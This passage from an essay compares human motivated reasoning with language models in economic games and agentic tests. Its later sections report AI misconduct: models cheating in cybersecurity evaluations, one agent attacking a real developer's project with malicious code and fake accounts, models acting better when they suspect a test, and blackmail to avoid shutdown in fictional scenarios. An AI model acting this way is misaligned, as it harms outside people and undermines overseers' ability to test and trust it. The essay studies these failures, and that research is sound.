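A better experiment would study people whose beliefs differ from their party's. Conservatives who think gun bans reduce crime, for example, should read a table more accurately when it supports a ban if prior belief drives the errors, but when it counts against a ban if party loyalty does. Such people may not be rare, since political outlook correlated at only 0.24 with beliefs about gun control among the people Yu and Opfer surveyed. They may be less attached to their party than most, though, which would make the experiment understate the effect of loyalty.

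Researchers could also tell some participants, chosen at random, that members of their own party will see their answers. This would make it socially riskier to give an answer their party dislikes, without changing the table or what anyone believes about guns. A larger gap among the participants who were told this would be good evidence for Kahan's explanation.

### From misread data to conduct

People often need to get the facts right to treat others well. A city councillor who wants to reduce shootings can still vote for the wrong policy because she misread a table. Hume thought reason could correct this kind of mistake, and the better replications suggest he was right, since people who were good with numbers understood unwelcome results more often than other people did.

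The more numerate people were no more even-handed, however. Suppose one councillor correctly reads 50 per cent of the tables that suit her party and 41 per cent of those that do not. A more numerate colleague might manage 70 and 61 per cent. He makes fewer mistakes, but both favour their own side by 9 points. His skill with numbers will not make him more impartial when he has to judge between his own group and another.

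The implications of these experiments for cheating or keeping someone else's money are less clear. A person deciding whether to return an overpayment stands to gain personally and can choose which facts to look at. She may well stop thinking when she finds an excuse, as a partisan may stop at the first comparison that suits him. But participants in the table experiments gained no money by misreading the data. Kahan's explanation also assumes that people's mistakes about policy do them almost no harm, whereas an engineer who has to drive across a bridge every day has a strong reason to judge it correctly.

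### Noticing bias in oneself

People who reason well could correct for their own bias if they noticed it. Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), the psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether intelligent people have a smaller blind spot.

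In one study, university students read descriptions of common reasoning errors, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. They rated how likely they and other students were to make each error. On average, they thought other students were more prone to these errors than they were themselves. This blind spot was at least as large among students with higher cognitive ability, and if anything slightly larger.

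An able student who thinks she is less biased than average could be right, but West and colleagues also tested the students on the errors themselves, and those without a blind spot were no better at avoiding them. All the students were at university, so the study provides less evidence about people with low ability.

Whether ability reduces bias seems to depend on how obvious the risk of bias is. Ballarini and Sloman cite earlier work by Stanovich and West, who found that more able people reasoned more fairly when the task made it clear they should set their own views aside. For example, people who see both versions of a problem can easily notice that the versions differ only in which side they favour. When Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak looked at tasks where the conflict was hidden, ability was unrelated to how far people favoured their own side. Everyday life is usually more like these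 tasks, because voters don't see the same study with the result reversed.

Ballarini and Sloman's experiment suggests one way to reduce this bias. Before answering, some of the students had to choose between written interpretations of the data, including the two shortcuts and the correct comparison of ratios. Among the more numerate students, the gap between welcome and unwelcome data fell from 25 points to 3, and accuracy rose from 43 to 68 per cent. They apparently recognized the better argument once they saw it beside the others, although some also guessed that the study was about bias. The less numerate students became less biased too, but their accuracy fell from 28 to 13 per cent, perhaps because the shortcuts looked more convincing when written out as reasons.

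## Language models given tests designed for people

Most of the experiments described so far consist of a page of instructions and a choice, so researchers can give them to language models as well as to people. They can also give a model the same page a hundred times without it remembering earlier attempts.

### How developers train models to reason

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then to answer in ways that people approve of, for example by having people rate its answers and making the highly rated kinds more likely. To turn it into a reasoning model, they add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming problems. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and when the answer is right, training makes that kind of reasoning more likely. Howe and Carroll (2025),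 in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, note that performance has improved most on tasks like these. Such training raises reasoning ability but teaches little about how to treat other people, because the computer checks only whether the answer is right. A model's values come largely from the other training. Reasoning training can affect them too, since a model may learn to exploit a flaw in the checker instead of solving the problem.

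With some language models, researchers can switch the written reasoning on and off and leave everything else unchanged. Such a comparison is hard to make in people, because even brothers who differ in reasoning ability also differ in genes, friends and luck. Switching the reasoning on and off tests the effect of deliberation, much as giving volunteers more time in an economic game does. To test the effect of reasoning ability, researchers have to compare two models, only one of which was trained to reason, and such models usually differ in other ways too.

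### Reasoning models that keep their points

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested four pairs of models on six economic games, 100 times each. The prompts gave the rules and the points at stake, but did not tell the models what to aim for. In the public goods game, each of four players either kept 100 points or contributed them all. The table shows the results for the three games that measured cooperation.

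| Models, without and with reasoning | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 50% and 42% | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking (Google) | 47% and 30% | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49% and 28% | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on (Anthropic) | 41% and 32% | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

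OpenAI's two models differ greatly from each other, and so do Google's two. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, so R1 could not have cooperated much less. Claude is the only model in the table that played both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it gave away less in the dictator game but still cooperated almost every time in the other two games.

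Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o, which does not normally reason at length, work through the public goods game step by step. It contributed in 96 per cent of runs when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when it first wrote out 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by more than half. Deliberation made Claude only slightly less cooperative.

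The other three games tested whether models would give up points to punish bad behaviour. In one, a participant had taken points from somebody else, and the model could give up 6 of its own to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98 per cent of runs and o1 in 59 per cent. When a partner had not returned the model's generosity, GPT-4o punished in 13 per cent of runs and o1 in 4 per cent. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart. Reasoning made DeepSeek and Claude more willing to punish in some games and less willing in others, so the evidence that reasoning reduces punishment is weaker than the evidence that it reduces cooperation.

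The reasoning models' choices also reduced their own earnings when the game was repeated. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds of a public goods game, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. GPT-4o also contributed less as the rounds went on.

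Li and Shirado, who took their title from an early paper by Rand and two colleagues, argue that the models behave as people do, giving spontaneously and becoming greedy when they calculate. The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because later experiments found that deliberation changed human cooperation by a couple of percentage points, and perhaps not at all, whereas the gap between GPT-4o and o1 in the public goods game was 76 points.

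### Free-riding when players can punish it

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. Each copy also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group whose members could not. The prompts again gave the models no goal. The table includes three versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI model that users can set to reason more or less.

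| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat models** | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| **Reasoning models** | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

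Every chat model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. In the human experiment that the researchers adapted, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. The o1-mini players generated explicit reasons for their choices, including that without sanctions the "optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting is to free-ride".

The o1-mini players gained little from free-riding. They averaged 39.8 tokens a round, including an allowance for rewards and punishments, while the GPT-4o players averaged 48.1. If nobody had contributed or punished anyone, each player would have received 40. A player can profit from free-riding only while others contribute, and here the others were copies of the same model.

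The o3-mini model contributed more when it reasoned for longer, which complicates the claim that reasoning causes free-riding. But the researchers ran the high-effort version only once, as they did o1-preview, and the high-effort players switched between contributing a lot and contributing nothing. The contrast between Llama and o1-mini is better supported, because it largely held when the researchers changed the payoffs and rewrote the prompt as a story.

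### Newer models with generous and extortionate partners

In the autumn of 2026, de Melo, Feng and colleagues tested a later generation of reasoning models. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, presented as a choice between two investment projects, with partners that followed scripts. A generous partner always returned cooperation and often cooperated even after the model defected. An extortionate partner cooperated just often enough to tempt the model into cooperating, while making sure it earned at least as much as the model.

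The models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent of the time with extortionate ones. This looks more like reciprocity than greed. People with higher IQs treated their trust game partners in much the same way. The older models in the same research (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated with generous partners 74 per cent of the time.

A selfish player has reason to cooperate with a generous partner until the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. Defecting in that round earns the player 7 points instead of 5 and leaves the partner with 2. The table shows how often each model cooperated with generous partners in the last round, based on de Melo and colleagues' counts. Each newer model played 90 such games, and each older model played 351.

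| Developer | Older model | Newer reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 100% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 73% | Gemini 3: 61% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 72% | GPT-5.2: 0% |

People who played the same game cooperated 52 per cent of the time in the last round. In that round, Gemini 3 usually cooperated if the researchers had described its partner as cooperative and usually defected if they had described the partner as competitive. The descriptions did not affect what GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the last round. These two models cooperated about equally often over the 20 rounds, so their averages did not show that one always defected in the last round and the other never did.

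De Melo and colleagues also changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned more whatever the partner did. Even a selfish player who understands this "harmony game" should always cooperate. The newer models did so in every round, but the older ones cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time. One of them, GPT-4o, wrote that it was safer to defect because the partner had a competitive reputation. When the older models failed to cooperate, even though cooperating would have benefited both players, they may have been copying their partner or reacting to the word "competitive". Their cooperation in other games is therefore weak evidence of good values.

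### What else changes between generations

GPT-5.2 reasons at length and GPT-4o does not, but OpenAI also changed much else between them. De Melo and colleagues list the training data, model size, training on human feedback and safety training. Any of these could explain why GPT-4o usually cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 never did. The newer models also had to explain every decision in their experiment, while the older models' main results come from games in which they gave no explanations.

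Some evidence suggests that deliberation was not the main cause. The newer models still cooperated throughout the harmony game when the researchers set them to think as little as possible, except for one round in which Claude defected. Their better grasp of the game apparently came from training, not from how much they wrote before answering.

The best way to isolate the effect of deliberation is to switch it on and off in one model. Affonso (2026) did this in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a study of 25 models. Across ten kinds of cooperation game, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without reasoning and 39.3 per cent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than V3 (36.6 per cent against 31.0),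 the reverse of what Li and Shirado found. In these models, reasoning before each move made little difference.

Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability, size or generation did. Cooperation fell over successive generations of OpenAI's small models but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over successive generations of Google's Flash models. If better reasoning reliably made models selfish, both companies' models should have become less cooperative.

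One weakness of these comparisons is that the leading models played only against scripted opponents, once in each combination of game and opponent, while the cheaper ones also played each other. A model that returns cooperation will look less cooperative if it meets more defectors. But differences in opponents cannot explain the gap between the most and least cooperative models, because even when the opponent had just cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2 per cent.

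The details of an experiment can matter as much as the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed every time in Li and Shirado's public goods game and cooperated in 96 per cent of their prisoner's dilemmas. In Affonso's games it cooperated only 8 per cent of the time overall and 13 per cent in the opening round, before it had seen how any opponent played. The two studies used different wording and payoffs, and Affonso's prompts stated the number of rounds. Hartshorne and May found that a child who cheated on one test might be honest on the next, and a model's behaviour in one game seems to predict its behaviour in another even less reliably.

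### Whether defecting for points is wrong

When o1 keeps its points, it may simply be answering what looks like a question about game theory. A student who writes "defect" in answer to an economics exam question about a prisoner's dilemma played for points has wronged nobody, and would probably get full marks. Models are trained on many such exams, and reasoning models get extra training in finding the answer a marker will accept.

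Some prompts make this interpretation almost unavoidable. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the instructions tell the model that its goal is to maximize its total points. One version names the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", and a model that defects in the last round is following its instructions. Another version describes defecting as exploiting the other person for personal gain, so the instruction to maximize points conflicts with a hint that defecting is wrong. De Melo and colleagues set no such goal, but they repeated the instructions from the human experiment, in which points earned tickets for a $30 lottery.

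This defence is weaker for Li and Shirado's experiments, because they never asked the models to maximize anything. GPT-4o and o1 received the same prompts, but o1 much more often treated its own points as the goal. That assumption could do harm outside a game. A company that asks an AI agent to negotiate with a supplier will probably specify the price and delivery date. It probably won't specify how far the agent may take advantage of a supplier who has misread the contract, so the agent will have to make its own assumption.

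A better test removes both the instruction to be selfish and the reward for it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had a cooperative objective and could help each other without giving anything up. OpenAI's o3 still withheld help, and its private reasoning used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times. Both o3 and GPT-5 mini began to write about trading, although the environment had no market. This does not look like a correct answer to the problem they were given. They may have carried over habits from bargaining problems where those habits did not apply. That would be a failure of reasoning as much as of values, but the other players would go without help either way. GPT-4.1 mini rarely withheld anything on purpose, but did badly because it could not manage the task.

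Researchers can also tell the model what the points stand for. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) compares plain versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game with versions about protecting privacy, producing goods cleanly and reporting honestly under a contract. The models' behaviour varied with the story, and every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game.

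Reasoning can have the opposite effect when the prompt poses an openly moral question. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and you will lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000 if you correct the mistake. The models favoured the honest option about 80 per cent of the time when they had to answer at once, and more often when they reasoned first. Their choices generally became more honest the longer they reasoned. The effect appeared in models from several developers, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

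The reasoning seemed to increase honesty without building a case for it. Yuan and colleagues removed the final decision from each piece of reasoning and asked another model to predict it. The predictions were about 97 per cent accurate when the decision was honest, but no better than chance when it was dishonest. Dishonest choices were also less stable. Rewording the dilemma or running it again often turned a dishonest choice into an honest one, but seldom did the reverse. Yuan and colleagues suggest that writing at length moves a model away from unstable answers and back towards its usual honest ones.

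If that is right, reasoning tends to reinforce whatever values the rest of a model's training has given it. This doesn't fit GPT-4o in the public goods game, though, where it usually contributed but did so less often when it reasoned. Perhaps reasoning helps a model work out what kind of question it faces, so that it applies game theory to a table of points and ethics to a story about a teammate. Nobody has tested this by giving the same models one dilemma in both forms, with reasoning on and off. Yuan and colleagues also measured only which option a model chose in a hypothetical situation, where it lost nothing by turning down $100,000.

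### Reasoning towards a conclusion

The Americans who misread Kahan's gun-control table already had party loyalties. Language models have no party, so researchers looking for motivated reasoning in them have to find or supply something else for them to defend.

One way to give a model a group identity is to assign it a persona. In 2025, Dash and colleagues told models to answer as people with particular traits, such as a political affiliation, and gave them the gun-control data. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, cite this as evidence that such personas can bias models in ways that resemble human motivated reasoning. But a model told to speak as a partisan may misread the data because it predicts that the partisan would. The result may show that models have learned how partisans reason, without showing that their own reasoning is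 biased.

*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that partisan personas made models' opinions of political messages diverge more. With a neutral persona, the models generally avoided strongly endorsing messages that used persuasive techniques. Since a short instruction could change the answers this much, the answers probably did not reflect a stable political attitude.

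Pate and colleagues repeated four experiments on political opinion, originally run on 8,558 people, with ten models from five developers, without giving the models personas. Some versions of the prompts tried to stir up party loyalty, for example by warning that respondents would have to justify their party affiliation. Others asked for balanced judgment. In people, the appeals to loyalty had pulled opinions towards the party line. No model's opinions followed the human pattern closely from one version to the next, and reasoning models did not match it clearly better or worse than other models. The models had been given no group identity, so they had no reason to have the loyalty that the prompts appealed to. Some models declined to answer so often that the researchers had to leave them out of the comparisons, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was left out of all four.

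A motive can also come from the question itself. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. The hint takes the place of group identity, though it resembles pressure from a teacher more than loyalty to a party. Models often switched to the favoured option and then wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the hint. By contrast, Asch's volunteers, who went along with a group's wrong answer, admitted afterwards that they should not have.

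Howe and Carroll studied a motive that developers could create by accident. Using reinforcement learning, they rewarded one version of Llama 3 8B, a small model, for recommending a smaller payment now over a larger one later. They rewarded another version for complying with harmful requests, such as requests for help robbing a bank. They then gave each trained model a list of principles that conflicted with the behavior it had been rewarded for, and told it to reason through them before answering.

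As training went on, the model followed the principles less and less, and its reasoning became more strained. It played down the principles or reinterpreted them until they seemed to permit what training had rewarded. In one case it concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the essay would anger people and lead them to fight racism. The preference rewarded in training is a closer match to group identity than a persona is, because the model was not prompted to defend it. The same thing happened with preferences unrelated to safety. One model reasoned from cautious principles to a gamble, and another reasoned from bold principles to the safe choice.

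Howe and Carroll had a larger model rate how motivated the reasoning was from 1 to 5. One of them independently rated 50 examples and came within a point of the larger model on 46, so the scores are probably sound. The prompt may have exaggerated the effect. For the choices about money and risk, it asked the model to state which choice was right before going through the principles, which encourages it to justify an answer it has already given. When the researchers simply told the model to follow the principles, motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, but less steadily.

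The experiment trained only one small model, so it cannot show whether a better reasoner would rationalize more, as Kahan's theory would predict, or would notice the contradiction and follow the principles. It does show that written reasoning can make a bad answer harder to catch. A small model checking the answers sometimes flagged a violation when it saw the answer alone, but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning.

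## AI agents that judge an act wrong and do it anyway

Developers increasingly use language models as agents. An agent gets a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, and may then work for hours without anyone approving each step. It can therefore cheat or harm someone in ways that a model answering a single question can't.

Kohlberg's interviews would be a poor way to predict how such an agent behaves. Models have almost certainly been trained on decades of discussion of the Heinz dilemma, so a model could give a stage 6 answer from memory. A model's written statements about its own conduct are more useful, because researchers can compare them with what it did.

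The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made this comparison for cheating. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, and the rules limit what it may attack. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating if it went outside those limits or otherwise broke the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, did this.

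The models did not reliably admit what they had done when AISI asked them about it afterwards, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but in some runs a model considered in its written reasoning whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

### A test that reached a real software project

In the summer of 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. It had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. A week later, AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in 10 of the runs had acted against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine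 of its 43 runs.

AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused the code, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026).

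During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI's researchers were at first unsure how far the agent had treated the situation as fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

That mistake would have been understandable in four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, because the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access but had accidentally connected it to the internet. To find out whether Mythos 5 had made a similar mistake, AISI had to vary what the model knew about the maintainer.

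### Replaying the attack with the facts made clear

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode with no internet connection. They used the fact that when the record of an agent's work grows too long, the agent condenses it into a summary and continues from that.

The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 then continued its task from the edited summary, while a simulator generated realistic responses to its actions. They ran this 25 times for each of nine versions of the summary, ranging from no additions to all 16. Separately,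 they gave the model the same summaries and asked it about the maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. The additions had no effect on what it did. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. (The researchers counted preparing for a harmful act as continuing, as well as attempting or completing one.)

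The answers and the attacks came from separate runs. Mythos 5 attacked every time, so its result can't be explained by attacks happening only in the runs where it would have answered wrongly.

Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered that doing so would harm real people: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

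The size of the gap depended partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked simply whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). Asking whether an attack would harm a real person may hint at the right answer, so it probably makes a model look more aware of the harm than it was while working.

### Why the answers and the conduct came apart

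Perhaps Mythos 5 assumed that the maintainer was simulated, and dropped the assumption only when someone asked. Its answers offer some support for this. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad reasons that models gave for concluding that the maintainer was not real. Some answers pointed out that the maintainer used AI coding tools, as many programmers do. Others noted that the dates on the site were in 2026, which was the actual year. Mythos 5 also started from a good moral principle, that no responsible test would require an attack on a stranger, but used it to argue that the victim could not be a real stranger.

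All the bad reasons supported the conclusion that would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every step of the runs with all 16 additions. The further it got into the task, the more often it said the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

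Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, and suspect that the motive was finishing the task. Training may have rewarded models for reaching any conclusion that let them continue, true or not. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, since they don't know the details of Anthropic's training. A simpler explanation is that cybersecurity exercises often do involve invented people, and a model that strongly expects them will accept weak evidence that it has met one. But that expectation should have weakened once the summary contradicted it, and should not have grown stronger as the task went on.

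A second explanation is that the models could judge the attack but did so only when asked. When they attacked, their written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of runs, depending on the model. In Rest's terms, the other runs look like failures of moral sensitivity, as when the bookkeeper never notices that a customer has paid twice.

However, written reasoning is an incomplete record of what goes on in a model. Anthropic found in its own tests that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its researchers examined the model's internal activity and concluded that it was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them. If that also held in AISI's test, Mythos 5 could have registered that the attack was wrong without writing it down. That would be a true judgment–action gap, like that of the participants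 who told Milgram they had done wrong by obeying him.

One more replay helps to decide between these explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues kept all 16 additions and put in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 then attacked in 3 of 25 runs instead of all 25. The researchers were concerned that it attacked at all, and with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. But the fall is at least as informative, because Mythos 5 could evidently refrain from attacking and did so in most runs when directly prohibited, though 16 pieces of information about the victim had not stopped it. That information was enough to change its answers, but apparently carried too little weight, or did not come up at all, when the model was choosing its next step.

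This makes an innocent mistake about the maintainer the least likely of the three explanations for the replays, though it may have contributed more to the original attack, when the summary was still misleading. To separate the other two, researchers could ask the model partway through whether the next step would harm anyone, leave its answer in the record, and let the same run continue. If the model usually stopped after answering yes, the main problem would be that it had not considered the harm earlier, whereas if it continued, the problem would be that it gave the harm too little weight.

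### Newer models and the suspicion of a test

Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a fluke. In each, a model was given a summary of earlier failed attempts and worked on a cybersecurity challenge with a specified target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

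| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
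| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack if it were better at hacking or had an easier target. Its conduct alone would make it look as scrupulous as Opus 5.5.

Two of the other figures are hard to interpret. Opus 4.8 reasoned for so long that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, and it might have attacked more often with more room. In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may have considered the attack harmless, though it was still breaking the rules of its task.

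Across three successive OpenAI models, the rate of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations rose from 0 to 7 to 32 per cent. The increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was the main finding of UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then fell almost to zero with Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is presumably at least as capable as Mythos 5, so greater ability does not always lead to more attacks. Greater ability may have made attacks possible for models that were already inclined to try them.

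The improvement in the later Claude models may also be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that the task might be a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend in only 2 per cent of runs. The later Claude models mentioned this much more often, and models generally don't attack when they suspect such a test. Clever children in Hartshorne and May's studies may likewise have behaved better because they suspected they were being tested.

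XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the difference came from better training or greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment. Training and test awareness may both have contributed. More capable models will probably get better at recognizing tests, which would make good results harder to trust as the models' mistakes become more serious.

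### Cheating rates and capability

Attacking a stranger's software project is an extreme way to break the rules. In its cybersecurity tests, UK AISI also found models cheating by searching the internet for solutions and probing the testing software for the answer. Methods varied widely between models, and a model sometimes tried several in the same run.

Greater capability could raise or lower the rate of cheating. A better model can finish more tasks honestly and so has less reason to cheat, just as bright children in the 1920s had less use for an answer key. It may also be better at recognizing when it is being tested. But it could find ways to cheat that a weaker model would miss.

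In some cases, models clearly cheat partly because they cannot solve the task honestly. AISI misconfigured a cybersecurity test, leaving no honest solution. The model kept looking for another way and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. To test whether some models cheat less because they are more honest or because they have less need to, researchers could choose tasks for each model so that all the models fail equally often when they cannot cheat, then give them the opportunity.

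AISI tested five models and found no clear relation between how capable they were and how often they cheated. It concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. With so few models, the test could have missed a moderate trend. But it should have shown a strong tendency for more capable models to cheat more, or a tendency to cheat less that was strong enough for developers to rely on.

A low rate in one kind of test also doesn't reliably predict a low rate in another. Claude Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in only 1 per cent of its runs in the 100 scenarios, but it frequently continued the attack in the replays of the original incident. Those replays began just before the model was due to submit the malicious code, and a model may be more likely to continue an attack than to start one. All of these tests involved hacking, so models may behave differently in ordinary work.

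### Training a model on its own best advice

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training to improve the conduct of older Claude models. Researchers had found in 2025 that models from several developers would sometimes misbehave in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues used three such scenarios, which gave the model an opportunity to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average across the three.

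The researchers first wrote thousands of similar scenarios, collected about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation, and trained it on those. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent.

They then kept the same kind of scenario but changed the responses. While generating the examples, they added instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethical obligations, then removed those instructions before training. The model still resisted the temptation in every example, but now it tended to explain why instead of ignoring it. Training on the best set of these examples cut misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, and a set almost three times as large cut it to about 1 per cent.

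Next, the researchers trained the model on examples unlike the tests. In these, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around somebody's oversight, and asked the model for advice. The model had no decision of its own to make and no tools to misuse. It gave a thoughtful answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This training worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

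| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None of these | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advising users on their dilemmas | About 1% |
| Advising users, without the final rewriting of answers | 19% |

The last row shows that the training's effect depended on the quality of the advice. In the final step of preparing the examples, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit better. Without that step, the training had almost no effect. The subject and format stayed the same and only the answers differed, whereas the trials on students' meat purchases could not separate the effect of the argument from that of the discussion around it.

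Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised the advice itself, so the training did not need a better reasoner to supply the answers. The model could already make sound judgments about other people's dilemmas while blackmailing people in its own. The training seems to have brought its conduct closer to judgments it could already make with some prompting. This gives some support to the view that moral reasoning can affect conduct, but it is little evidence of whether greater reasoning ability would do so by itself.

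Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering many kinds of misconduct, and the model trained to give advice misbehaved least on its overall measure. Training on cases like the original tests had improved scores on those tests without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Such training can make the remaining misbehaviour harder to notice, because it may no longer show up in the tests.

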